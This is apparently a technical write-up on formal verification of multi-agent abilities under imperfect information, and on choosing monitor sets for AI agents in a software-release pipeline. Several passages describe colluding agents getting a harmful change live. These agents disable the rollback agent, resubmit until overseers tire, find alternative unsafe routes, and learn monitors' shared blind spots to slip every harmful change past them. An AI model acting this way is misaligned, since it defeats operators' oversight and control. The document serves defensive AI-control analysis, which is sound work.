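Yadav and Sardina's results reflect the same difference in memory. With achievement goals, their algorithm must track which goals each agent has already achieved, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents and goals. With reactive maintenance goals, it runs in polynomial time, presumably because the current state alone shows which goals need action.

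If W does not resubmit, that is only weak evidence that it wanted the change to go live just once. W may not have noticed the rollback, may be waiting for B to become less attentive, or may have given up because B withdraws everything.

Operators also can't tell from resubmission whether agents are aiming for recurrence (GF live) or persistence (FG live). Without B's help, the most W, R1 and D can do towards FG live is resubmit each time, and they would do the same for GF live. Their behaviour towards B is more informative, because agents that want the change to stay live forever have a reason to disable B or win it over, while agents content with repeated releases do not need to. The four-state model has no action for disabling B, so operators who want to look for such attempts have to add one.

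The strength of the evidence depends on how often agents resubmit for other reasons. Suppose the operators initially consider the two kinds of goal equally likely, and expect agents with a maintenance goal to resubmit after 90 percent of rollbacks and agents with an achievement goal after 30 percent. One resubmission raises the probability of a maintenance goal from 50 to 75 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent if the two responses are independent. If an automatic retry makes both kinds of agent resubmit 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 50 percent however many resubmissions the operators see.

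Operators may be able to gather this evidence without a real release. Alamdari and colleagues predict violations by sampling several continuations of the same history and counting how many break a rule within the next three steps. Operators could add a rollback to a copy of the log and sample the agents' next actions many times. Three steps are just enough for a harmful change to go from idle to live. The test would be misleading if the agents recognised that the rollback was simulated and behaved differently.

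## What the agents can see, remember and tell each other

So far we have assumed that every agent always knows the current state (perfect information). Real agents often see only part of it, so a group may have a strategy that would secure an outcome but not know enough to follow it.

### A safe with an unknown code

Jamroga uses the example of a safe with a one-digit code, either 0 or 1. A guard sets the code in the morning. Later a robber enters a digit, which opens the safe if it is right and sets off an alarm if it is wrong. Under the definitions used so far, the robber can force the safe open with the strategy "enter 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1". But the robber does not know the code, so he cannot follow this strategy.

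Two states are indistinguishable to an agent if they look the same to it. The agent must have the same actions available in both, since otherwise it could tell them apart by its options. A strategy is uniform if the agent takes the same action in all states that are indistinguishable to it. Under imperfect information, every member of a coalition must use a uniform strategy. The robber has two uniform strategies, entering 0 whatever the code is and entering 1 whatever the code is. Each fails for one of the two codes, so at the start of the day the robber cannot guarantee that the safe opens.

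In the release system, each agent has a real choice in only one state, so every strategy is uniform. Limited information would matter if W could submit both harmful and harmless changes and the reviewers could not tell them apart. R1 and R2 could still prevent a harmful release by rejecting everything. But they could not guarantee both that no harmful change goes live and that every harmless change gets approved, because they would have to treat identical-looking changes differently. Assuming perfect information would wrongly imply that they could guarantee both.

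### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing the strategy

Adding the condition that the agents know they can force the outcome is not enough. The robber knows that one of the two digits opens the safe, but not which one. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) points out that different strategies may work in states that look the same, so an agent can know that a winning strategy exists without knowing what to do.

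Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability, each implying the ones before it. The table applies them to the robber after the guard has set the code to 0.

| Level of ability | Does the robber have it? |
|---|---|
| Some strategy works, even if the agent cannot follow it | yes |
| Some uniform strategy works from the actual state | yes, "always enter 0" |
| The agent knows that some uniform strategy works | yes |
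| There is a uniform strategy that the agent knows works | no |

The second level is called objective ability and the fourth subjective ability. Defenders need subjective ability because they have to pick the right strategy themselves. Suspected agents are a concern even if they have only objective ability, since the robber gains subjective ability if anyone shares the code.

Under Jamroga's standard definition of subjective ability, a group can bring about an outcome only if it has a joint strategy that works from every state that any member considers possible. Adding a member can therefore make a coalition less powerful. For example, someone who knows the code can open a safe alone, but the pair may not count as able to open it if a colleague joins who thinks the safe might have locked itself permanently. The search for minimal forcing coalitions assumes that a coalition is at least as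 powerful as any smaller coalition it contains. The search is therefore better run with objective ability, or with the assumption that members pool what they know, because in both cases extra members never reduce a coalition's power.

### Memory

An agent with a memoryless strategy chooses its action based only on what it sees now, while an agent with perfect recall can use everything it has seen so far. Even with perfect recall, an agent must act the same way after histories it can't tell apart. For the four basic patterns of ATL formula, memory makes a difference under imperfect information but not under perfect information.

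In another of Jamroga's examples, a doctor has a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases, each with its own treatment. A blood test would show which disease the patient has, but suppose the doctor can read the result only on a screen outside the treatment room. A doctor with perfect recall orders the test, reads the result, returns and gives the right treatment. A memoryless doctor has to do the same thing on every visit to the patient, so one who orders a test on the first visit will order another on each later visit and never treat the patient.

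Language-model agents usually act on a record of earlier steps. Dantas and colleagues define them as agents that produce plans from a task and a history of observations. An agent that loses this record between sessions can keep notes in a file. It is therefore safest to assume that suspected agents have perfect recall and that defenders have only the memory their logs and procedures reliably provide.

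### Pooling knowledge

Agents who cannot find a winning strategy separately may find one by sharing what they know. Jamroga describes a safe with one agent at each digit of a binary code. Suppose the code has five digits and the safe opens if at least three agents send their correct digits at the same moment and nobody sends a wrong one. Each agent knows whether its digit matches each neighbour's. The agents at the two ends also know their own digits.

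No agent knows three digits. But the first agent knows its own digit and whether the second digit is the same, and the second agent knows whether the third digit matches its own. Together these two agents can work out the first three digits. They still need the third agent to send one of the digits, so carrying out the break-in takes a larger group than planning it.

Agents may need to share information more than once. In Jamroga's market example, a company that cannot recognise market conditions consults two experts, who each recognise a different condition. In one state of the market, the experts together can tell the company at once how to succeed. In another, the company has to wait and then ask again, because it has no memory and cannot tell the moment before waiting from the moment after. An operator who cut the channel after the first message would stop only the plan that involves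 waiting.

A formula stating that pooled knowledge is sufficient can be true even if the agents have no way to pool it. A modeller who is unsure what the agents can tell each other can include messages as actions, or assume that suspected agents share everything. Assuming full sharing seems reasonable for a team like the 1,000 Fermat agents, which had a shared database.

### What algorithms can still decide

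The backward algorithm builds a strategy one state at a time. This fails under imperfect information, because an agent's choice in one state also fixes its choice in every state that looks the same. The memoryless doctor can order a test and reach a situation from which some memoryless strategy cures the patient. But these two steps can't be combined into one memoryless strategy, because the doctor would have to both order a test and give a treatment in the same situation.

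The problem is hard even for a single memoryless agent, as a game based on a logical formula such as (x₁ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) shows. An opponent picks one of the bracketed clauses, then the agent picks a variable in it and declares that variable true or false. The agent wins if its declaration makes the clause true. When it makes the declaration, it sees only the variable, not the clause, so it must give each variable the same value whichever clause the opponent picked. The agent can therefore force a win exactly when some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

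*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual method for memoryless strategies. The algorithm guesses a uniform strategy for the coalition, deletes the transitions the strategy never uses, and checks that the condition holds on every remaining path. In the worst case, an ordinary computer has to try every such strategy. An agent with two actions for each of 20 distinguishable situations has about a million memoryless strategies, and three such agents have about 10^18 joint strategies.

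The table gives Jamroga's results for models that list every state and transition.

| Coalition and memory | Formulas | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| at most two agents, with or without memory | one step only | polynomial time |
| three or more agents, with or without memory | one step only, without nesting | NP-complete |
| any coalition, memoryless | ATL | Δ₂P-complete |
| any coalition, memoryless | ATL\* | PSPACE-complete |
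| one agent, perfect recall | ATL | EXPTIME-complete |
| two or more agents, perfect recall | ATL | undecidable |

Δ₂P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case.

Most checkers read a compact description of the system instead of a full list of its states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that for such descriptions, checking ATL with memoryless strategies is P^NEXP-complete, correcting an earlier classification that was too low. This class is like Δ₂P, except that its solver handles problems that take nondeterministic exponential time. For one-step formulas, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the strategy only has to work from the actual state, but P^NEXP-complete if the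 coalition must also know that the strategy works.

### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

Alur and colleagues had announced the undecidability result based on another researcher's unpublished work. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof uses Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever halts.

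Dima and Ţiplea turn any such machine into a game with three agents and finitely many states. In this game, agents 1 and 2 can force the condition "ok" to hold forever if and only if the machine never halts. Agent 3's choices determine which tape cell, or which border between two cells, a run follows. Every two moves in the game correspond to one step of the machine.

Agents 1 and 2 cannot see which part of the tape they are dealing with. The run for a cell looks the same to agent 1 as the run for the border on one side of the cell, and the same to agent 2 as the run for the border on the other side. Each agent has to act the same way in runs that look the same to it, so an action that is right for one cell also affects the run next to it. The other agent then carries the effect on to the next cell, which is how the movement of the machine's head passes along the tape.

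If the agents depart from the machine's rules, some run reaches an error state. Agents 1 and 2 can therefore keep "ok" true only by simulating the machine correctly, and if the machine halts, they have no correct next move. An algorithm that could always determine whether they can force "ok" would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The game has few states, but its histories can be arbitrarily long, so they can represent an unlimited tape. The proof also needs two coalition members with different views. The result rules out an algorithm that works for every model, but particular models may still be easy to analyse.

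### Ways to get an answer

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- **Memoryless strategies.** There are only finitely many of them, so an algorithm can try them all.
- **Fully pooled knowledge.** Dima, Enea and Guelev assume a virtual supervisor that receives every member's observations and tells each member what to do. Checking is then decidable even with perfect recall, because the coalition in effect becomes a single agent.
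- **Hierarchical observation.** The agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove decidability for formulas that respect such a ranking.
- **A deadline.** If the outcome must occur within a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many histories to consider.

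When a formula is hard to check, approximation can also help. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) replaces the formula with two easier ones, one stricter and one looser. If the stricter formula is true, the coalition has the ability, and if the looser one is false, it does not. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The looser formula assumes perfect information. The stricter one was harder to find, because just running the backward algorithm with uniform actions can wrongly show that a coalition has an ability or that it lacks one.

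*STV+Reductions* (2023) presents a tool that includes this approximation and can shrink the model first. The tool can also search for a strategy directly with a method called DominoDFS, which drops a partial strategy when it finds another that leaves fewer possible results. The tool shows the user any winning strategy it finds.

*Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) presents an algorithm that starts with a strategy that wins with perfect information, then reduces the number of places where it requires different actions in states that look the same. In tests on random games and a model of drones, the algorithm found fully usable winning strategies where the other methods consistently failed, provided that few states looked alike. When many states look alike, it is more promising to search through uniform strategies, which require the same action in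 states that look the same, because there are then fewer of them. The algorithm can also return an imperfect strategy when no perfect one exists, which could be useful for oversight because a plan that usually works may be dangerous too.

### A rule for suspects and defenders

Assuming that suspected agents have perfect information never understates their power, because an agent that sees everything can ignore some of what it sees. If they cannot force an outcome with perfect information, they cannot force it with less. The same assumption is unsafe for defenders, because the strategy it gives them may depend on information they don't have.

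| What to check | What to assume about the coalition | Result that carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Can suspected agents force the outcome? | they see the whole state | they cannot |
| Can defenders prevent it? | they see only what they really see | they can |

Both checks avoid the undecidable problem. With perfect information, memory doesn't affect whether basic ATL formulas are true, so the ordinary backward algorithm also covers suspects with perfect recall. Tools that assume perfect information, such as ATL\*AS by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, are suitable for checking suspects. For defenders, finding a memoryless uniform strategy is enough, since defenders with memory can follow it too.

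The two robots and their carriage show how much the assumption can matter for defenders. Robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 only if it acts differently at positions 0 and 2. If it cannot tell those two positions apart, it cannot keep the carriage away from position 1, even with memory.

The other two results are less informative. Suspects who can force the outcome with perfect information may not know enough to do it in practice, so the check is worth repeating with the information they really have, assuming they pool it. If they can no longer force the outcome, the operators are relying on a secret, such as the code to the safe, and need to consider how the suspects might learn it. If the defenders have no usable strategy for preventing the outcome, the suspects may still be unable to force it.

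The rule for suspects has an exception. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, point out that the usual definition lets everyone outside the coalition respond in any way, even if the coalition has limited information. This can make suspects look weaker than they are. Suppose an inspector always checks the same one of two queues, and an author can try again after a failure. The author does not know which queue is checked, but can try one and then the other and be certain to succeed by the second try. Under ordinary ATL the author cannot guarantee success, because the inspector might switch queues.

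Zhang and colleagues therefore give each agent its own type of information and memory, and their prototype tool checks formulas under those limits. If the check for defenders shows that they have a usable strategy that prevents the outcome whatever anyone else does, operators can also rely on suspects being unable to force it, however much the suspects know or remember.

The rule concerns only guaranteed success. A robber who guesses the code opens the one-digit safe half the time, and a safe with a 20-digit binary code, which Jamroga considers more realistic, about one time in a million. Under the rule, the robber is unable to open either safe, because a guess can fail.

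### Limits on resources and on complicated strategies

A strategy can be uniform and still be too complicated to follow. In *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024) study natural strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. In their voting example, the voter scans the ballot if one is available, enters a vote, checks its signature, confirms or cancels the vote depending on the check, shreds any receipt and otherwise does nothing. The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, so an analyst can limit how complicated a strategy may be by setting a maximum size.

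Conditions may also refer to past events, which gives agents some memory without making the problem undecidable. In systems with chance, checking what agents can achieve with deterministic natural strategies is Δ₂P-complete, with or without this memory.

This limit makes sense for human defenders because a reviewer is more likely to follow a checklist with three rules than a plan with hundreds of exceptions. A prevention strategy is therefore more reliable if it fits within a tight size limit.

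Setting a size limit for suspected AI agents is risky, and it would not help in the release system, because W needs only the rule "if the system is idle, submit; otherwise wait", and R1 and D need rules just as short. More capable agents can also write a program to carry out a complicated plan. A limit based on what a person could keep track of would be far too low for a team that manages thousands of subtasks, as the Fermat agents did.

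Agents may also find alternatives when their first plan is blocked. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that used tools to carry out transactions. Even when 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it is a reason not to assume that suspected agents will use only simple strategies.

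Resource limits are safer to assume if something outside the agents enforces them. For example, if the deployment service accepts only one deployment a day from D, the modeller can include the remaining allowance in the state. An instruction to D to deploy only once a day doesn't count, because nothing outside the agents enforces it. The limit must also apply to the whole coalition. If R1 has an unused allowance of its own and can deploy on D's behalf, the coalition can deploy twice a day.

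## Choosing which agents to monitor

The operators of the release system do not have to control all five agents to stop a harmful release. For example, they could put a monitor on D that examines every deployment and cancels the harmful ones before they take effect. The agents controlled this way form the monitor set. Three tests, each stricter than the one before, can be used to judge whether a monitor set is good enough.

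### Three tests for a monitor set

In the table, M is the monitor set and the outcome to avoid is a harmful change going live.

| Test | What must be true | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting test | The unmonitored agents cannot force the outcome by themselves. | ¬⟨⟨agents outside M⟩⟩ F live |
| Prevention test | The monitored agents could prevent the outcome if they chose to. | ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬live |
| Enforcement test | Once the monitor has removed certain actions of the agents in M, the outcome cannot occur at all. | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ¬live, in the reduced model |

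By the hitting-set rule, a set M of agents passes the hitting test exactly when it includes at least one member of every minimal forcing coalition. In the release system, {W}, {D} and {R1, R2} pass, and so does every larger set that includes one of these three sets.

If M passes the enforcement test, it also passes the prevention test, because the monitored agents must always have at least one action left and could prevent the outcome by keeping to the actions that remain. If M passes the prevention test, it also passes the hitting test, because preventing an outcome implies weakly blocking it.

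The converses are false. The inspector who has to guess between two queues passes the hitting test, since the author cannot force a change through, but fails the prevention test. The set {D} passes the prevention test even if the monitor does nothing, because D can prevent every harmful release by refusing to deploy. But D may be working with W and R1. If the monitor cancels only deployments of changes that no reviewer has approved, D can still deploy a harmful change that R1 approved, so {D} fails the enforcement test. {D} passes the enforcement test if the monitor cancels every harmful deployment.

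Only the enforcement test gives a guarantee. The hitting test shows that the unmonitored agents need help from an agent in M to bring about the outcome, and the prevention test shows that the agents in M could stop it together. In both cases, the agents in M could still decide to help bring it about.

A monitor that can't stop an agent's actions doesn't change what any agent or group can bring about. Suppose a monitor records D's deployments and sends a report the next morning. Every agent has the same actions as before, and those actions lead to the same states, so every formula about which groups can force which outcomes keeps the same truth value. The report may deter D, but that changes only what D is likely to do. It may also lead the operators to suspend D's credentials, but that is a separate action, and by then a harmful change will already have been live overnight.

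A monitor could also pass the enforcement test by cancelling every deployment, which would make the release system useless. Operators of a real system therefore need a second requirement, for example that harmless changes can still go live.

### Agents whose compliance is necessary or sufficient

The enforcement test is close to a question in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) about rules that some agents might break. The paper defines a normative system as a list of forbidden transitions. An agent that complies never takes the transitions forbidden to it, while an agent that doesn't comply may do anything. A monitor that reliably cancels an agent's forbidden actions therefore forces it to comply. To find out whether the rules work when a given group complies, one deletes that group's forbidden transitions from the model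 and checks whether the objective holds in what remains.

A coalition is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not other agents do. It is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members comply.

In the paper's example, four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and take turns picking up or putting back equipment. Agent a needs the printer and a PC at the same time, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The rule is that an agent holding everything it needs must put it all back on its next turn. The objective is for each agent to get everything it needs again and again, forever.

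If a ignores the rule, it can keep the printer forever and b will never get it. Likewise, if b ignores the rule, it can keep the printer from a, so {a, b} is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because c and d might each keep a scanner, leaving none for b. If c or d complies, at least one scanner stays in circulation. The sufficient coalitions are therefore {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d}.

Suppose the rules of the release system forbid W to submit a harmful change, the reviewers to approve it and D to deploy it. The minimal sufficient coalitions are {W}, {D} and {R1, R2}. No single agent's compliance is necessary, because the others can always stop the change. The release operators can therefore choose whom to monitor, whereas anyone enforcing the rule at the conference has to monitor both a and b.

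The definition of sufficiency mentions the other agents because an objective can fail when more agents comply. Suppose the operators want urgent fixes to remain possible, and the rules forbid either reviewer to approve anything on a Friday. If only R1 complies, R2 can still approve a fix that day, but if both comply, no one can. So {R1} is not sufficient for this objective, even though the objective holds when only R1 complies.

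Sufficiency is hard to check in general. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coalition is sufficient, or whether it is necessary, is co-NP-complete. When the answer is no, there is always a short proof, namely a group of compliant agents for which the definition fails. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the answer in every case.

Sufficiency is much easier to check for objectives such as "no harmful change is ever live", which must hold in every run. Compliance by more agents only removes possible runs, so it is enough to check the case where only the coalition's members comply. This check is the enforcement test, and it takes polynomial time. For these objectives, an agent's compliance is necessary exactly when the agent belongs to every sufficient coalition. This equivalence may not hold for objectives that require something to remain possible.

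Designing the rules is harder than checking them. Suppose the operators know which agents they can rely on and want to find out whether any set of rules would work as long as those agents comply. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which under standard assumptions puts it a level above the co-NP problems. An algorithm has to find rules that work and, for each candidate set, consider every group that might comply along with the reliable agents.

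### How many agents can break the rules

Operators who do not know which agents will comply may still be able to estimate how many will. Rules are k-sufficient if they achieve their objective whenever any k agents comply, and k-necessary if they achieve it only when at least k do. Rules that are both are k-robust, so they work exactly when k or more agents comply. The resilience of the rules is the largest number of agents that can ignore them, no matter which agents those are, without preventing the objective from being achieved.

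| System | Agents | k-sufficient from | Fewest compliant agents that can work | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Conference after a has left | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Conference where each agent needs only a PC | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Release system | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The original conference has a resilience of 0 because a or b alone can ruin it. If a leaves, the competition for the printer ends and any two of the other three are sufficient, so the rules are 2-robust. They are also 2-robust if all four agents need only a PC, because even if two of them keep a PC forever, the others can share the third.

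In the release system, it takes at least three agents to make a harmful change go live, so any two can ignore the rules without this happening. But the rules are not k-robust for any k, because compliance by D alone is enough to prevent a harmful change, while compliance by both R1 and B is not.

Resilience is most useful when operators cannot choose which agents comply, for instance when some agents belong to another company. When they can choose, relying on resilience can waste effort. An operator who knew only that the release rules are 3-sufficient might monitor three agents picked at random, when monitoring D alone would have been enough. Checking k-sufficiency and k-necessity is again co-NP-complete in general.

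### Measuring each agent's power

Counting treats all agents alike, but W matters more to a harmful release than R1 does. Power indices, which come from the study of voting, measure such differences. An agent is critical to a coalition if the coalition can force the outcome with the agent but not without it. An agent's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all agents. Its Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that, when agents join a coalition one at a time in random order, the coalition first becomes able to force the outcome when that agent joins.

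Six coalitions can make a harmful change go live. Each contains W, D and at least one reviewer, with or without B. W and D are critical to all six. R1 is critical to only two, {W, R1, D} and {W, R1, D, B}, because the other four include R2. R2 is also critical to two, and B to none. These counts add up to 16, so W has an index of 6/16, or 0.375.

| Agent | Going live, Banzhaf | Going live, Shapley-Shubik | Staying live forever, Banzhaf |
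|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.375 | 0.417 | 3/11 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.417 | 3/11 |
| R1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 1/11 |
| R2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 1/11 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3/11 |

The last column covers persistence, which requires W, D, a reviewer and B. B has no power over whether a change goes live, but it has as much power as any agent over whether the change stays live, so a ranking of agents for one outcome can't be relied on for the other.

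The same indices can measure how much each agent's compliance matters. An agent has power in this sense if its compliance often determines whether the rules work. A designer might want to spread this power evenly, to avoid depending on one agent.

Suppose three agents have Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and Shapley-Shubik indices of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The order of the agents is the same under both indices, but the first agent is three times as powerful as each of the others under Banzhaf and four times as powerful under Shapley-Shubik.

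These figures fit two different situations. The rules may work whenever the most powerful agent complies or both of the others do, in which case monitoring the most powerful agent is enough. Or they may work only when the most powerful agent and at least one of the others comply, in which case monitoring the most powerful agent alone is not enough.

The two situations are duals, which means the winning coalitions of one are the blocking coalitions of the other. If an agent is critical when it joins some coalition in one game, it is also critical in the dual when it joins the remaining agents. Both indices therefore give each agent the same value in a game and in its dual.

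The conference and the release system are a larger example. Compliance with the conference rules requires a, b and at least one of c and d to comply. Compliance with the release rules requires only W, or D, or both reviewers. Leaving aside B, which has no power, the Banzhaf indices for compliance are 0.375 for a, b, W and D, and 0.125 for c, d and each reviewer. Although the two systems have the same set of indices, the conference needs at least three compliant agents, while the release system needs only one if that agent is W or D.

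### Measuring power in workflows

Other measures are based on an agent's position in a workflow. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these with the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices. It describes workflows as Petri nets, diagrams in which each step uses up tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. The usability index measures the share of steps an agent can carry out, giving less weight to steps that other agents can also do. The gatekeeper index measures how many later steps depend on the steps an agent can do.

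In one test, three agents can all carry out the first two steps of a three-step workflow, but only agent a1 can carry out the last.

| Index | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here a1 can finish the workflow alone and no group can finish it without a1, so a1 is the agent to monitor. The voting indices give a1 all the power. The gatekeeper index rates the three agents equally, because no later step depends on the last step. It would also make D look unimportant in the release system, since deployment is the last step before a change goes live.

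A model of table football shows a similar pattern. The ball starts with the defenders and has to pass through midfield to the attackers, the only players who can score. With four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each attacker 0.224 and each defender 0.052. The gatekeeper index gives each defender 0.125 and each attacker 0.

But when Marino and colleagues increased the number of players from 6 to 20, the time needed to compute the two voting indices grew exponentially, while the time for the workflow measures hardly changed. They conclude that the voting indices are unsuitable for large real processes. That seems right for a method that goes through every coalition, though the count would be much shorter if many of the agents were interchangeable, like the 999 Fermat helpers.

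Their definition of a winning coalition is also weaker than being able to force an outcome. A coalition wins if its members can carry out every step of some route to the goal, assuming nobody outside it interferes. In the release system, the two definitions give the same coalitions for going live but not for staying live, because B can undo what the others have done.

### Why the most powerful agents may be the wrong ones to monitor

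Power indices and hitting sets are computed from the same information. *The Sets of Power* (Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía, 2024) shows that both can be computed for any yes-or-no condition on groups that stays true when a group gains members, such as "this coalition can force a harmful release." But an index scores each agent separately, while a monitor set has to include at least one member of every minimal forcing coalition.

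Suppose again that the operators add an emergency agent E that can put a change live on its own. E then has a Banzhaf index of 13/21, or about 62 percent of the power, while W and D have 3/21 each and the reviewers 1/21 each. Despite E's high index, monitoring only E would leave the ordinary route through W, a reviewer and D unmonitored. The monitor set has to contain E and also either W, D or both reviewers.

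A ranking by power is even less reliable when some agents take more effort to monitor than others. Suppose monitoring W takes 5 units of effort, because its code changes take a long time to read, while monitoring D takes 2 units and monitoring each reviewer takes 1.5. The minimal hitting sets then take 5 units for {W}, 2 for {D} and 3 for {R1, R2}. {D} takes the least effort to monitor, although W has as much power as D.

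If the cost of monitoring D rises to 4, the cheapest set becomes {R1, R2}, the two least powerful of the four agents that matter. Ranking agents by power divided by cost doesn't find this set. D scores 0.094, each reviewer 0.083 and W 0.075, so an operator who started with the highest score would pick D, at a cost of 4 instead of 3.

Different indices can also produce different rankings. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example, borrowed from the novel *Dune*, of a training course with six exercises. Failing them costs 10, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1 penalty points, and a trainee with 16 points or more is removed from the course. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices rank the second exercise above the third. The Deegan-Packel index, which is based only on the minimal sets of failures that would remove a trainee, ranks the third above the second.

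The order of these two exercises doesn't matter to someone who wants to keep a trainee on the course. Passing the first exercise is enough, because the other penalties total only 15. A trainee who can't pass the first has to pass the second and either the third or both of the two-point exercises. The minimal hitting sets give these combinations directly.

In a small system, operators don't need to rank the agents, because they can list the hitting sets and add up the cost of each. In a large system this can take too long, since finding the cheapest hitting set is NP-hard in general. A power index may then be a reasonable way to decide which agents to consider first, as long as the operators check that the final set passes the enforcement test.

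### When monitors miss harmful actions

The enforcement test assumes that a monitor cancels every forbidden action. Real monitors miss some, so monitoring only D may not be enough, even though {D} is the cheapest hitting set. Suppose W, R1, R2 and D all collude, and each monitor independently misses 20 percent of the harmful actions it examines.

| Monitor set | Cost | What the monitors must miss | Chance that a harmful change goes live |
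|---|---|---|---|
| {D} | 2 | the deployment | 20% |
| {D, R1} | 3.5 | the deployment | 20% |
| {D, R1, R2} | 5 | the deployment and at least one approval | 7.2% |
| {W, D} | 7 | the submission and the deployment | 4% |
| {W, D, R1, R2} | 10 | the submission, at least one approval and the deployment | 1.4% |

With {D, R1, R2}, the chance that the monitors miss at least one of the two approvals is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The chance that they miss both the deployment and at least one approval is 0.2 × 0.36, or 7.2 percent.

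Adding only R1 to {D} doesn't help, because the colluding agents can rely on R2's approval, which nobody checks. An extra monitor helps here only if it completes another hitting set that shares no members with the existing one. {D, R1, R2} contains two hitting sets with no shared members, {D} and {R1, R2}, and {W, D} also contains two, {W} and {D}. In each case, the change has to get past both sets. {W, D} works better because the change gets past {W} only if the monitor on W misses it, but gets past {R1, R2} if the monitor on either R1 or R2 misses it.

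Which set to monitor depends on L, the probability that the agents attempt a harmful release multiplied by the damage the release would do, in the same units as the monitoring costs. Moving from {D} to {D, R1, R2} costs 3 more units and reduces the chance of failure by 12.8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if L is above about 23. Moving on to {W, D} is worthwhile if L is above about 63, and monitoring all four agents is worthwhile if L is above about 117.

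These figures are for a single attempt. If the agents can keep trying without penalty, the probability that at least one of ten harmful changes gets through is about 34 percent, even when monitoring {W, D}. The monitors are much more useful if the operators suspend the agents involved after the first attempt they catch.

### Shared blind spots

A second monitor is useful to the extent that it catches harmful changes the first one misses. Monitors built on the same model, with similar prompts, may well miss the same ones. Suppose a tenth of all harmful changes are of a kind that no monitor recognises, and each monitor independently misses one in nine of the others. Each monitor still misses 20 percent overall, and half of those misses come from the shared blind spot. The table compares this case with those in which none or all of the misses come from the shared blind spot.

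| Monitor set | Cost | Independent misses | Half from a shared blind spot | All from a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {D} | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| {D, R1, R2} | 5 | 7.2% | 12.1% | 20% |
| {W, D} | 7 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| {W, D, R1, R2} | 10 | 1.4% | 10.2% | 20% |

If the monitors all miss the same changes, extra monitors don't help. If they share half their misses, the chance of failure never falls below 10 percent, however many agents the operators monitor. In that case, choosing {W, D} over {D, R1, R2} is worth the extra 2 units only if L is above about 200, compared with about 63 when misses are independent.

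To detect the problem, the operators have to give the monitors the same harmful changes and count how often they fail together. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal it, because every monitor misses 20 percent in all three cases. In a test with 200 changes, two monitors with independent misses would both miss about 8, and two that share half their misses would both miss about 22.

Even this test can underestimate the chance of failure, because the harmful changes in real attempts may not resemble those in the test. If W learns what the monitors overlook, it can write every harmful change so that they miss it, and the chance of failure is then close to 100 percent for every set in the table. It may therefore be worth paying more for monitors that work in different ways, such as a language model and a fixed program that compares the deployed files with an approved list.

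### Which coalitions are likely to form

So far we have assumed that every agent with any power over the release colludes. If the operators are sure that R2 will reject every harmful change, they can monitor {D, R1} and expect a failure only when the monitors miss both R1's approval and the deployment. The chance of this is 4 percent if the misses are independent, which matches {W, D} at half the cost. But if the operators are wrong about R2, the chance of failure is 20 percent.

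More generally, the operators could estimate the probability of each possible coalition, work out how often it would get past a given monitor set, and add up the results. It is safer to use these estimates to decide where to add a second layer of monitoring than to justify removing the first. In the example, D is still in the monitor set, so no minimal forcing coalition escapes monitoring altogether even if R2 is colluding.

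Game theory offers one way to estimate which coalitions will form. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a goal, written as a temporal formula, and assumes that agents can make binding agreements. An outcome is stable, or "in the core", if no group of agents who miss their goals in it could switch to a joint strategy that guarantees all their goals, whatever the other agents do.

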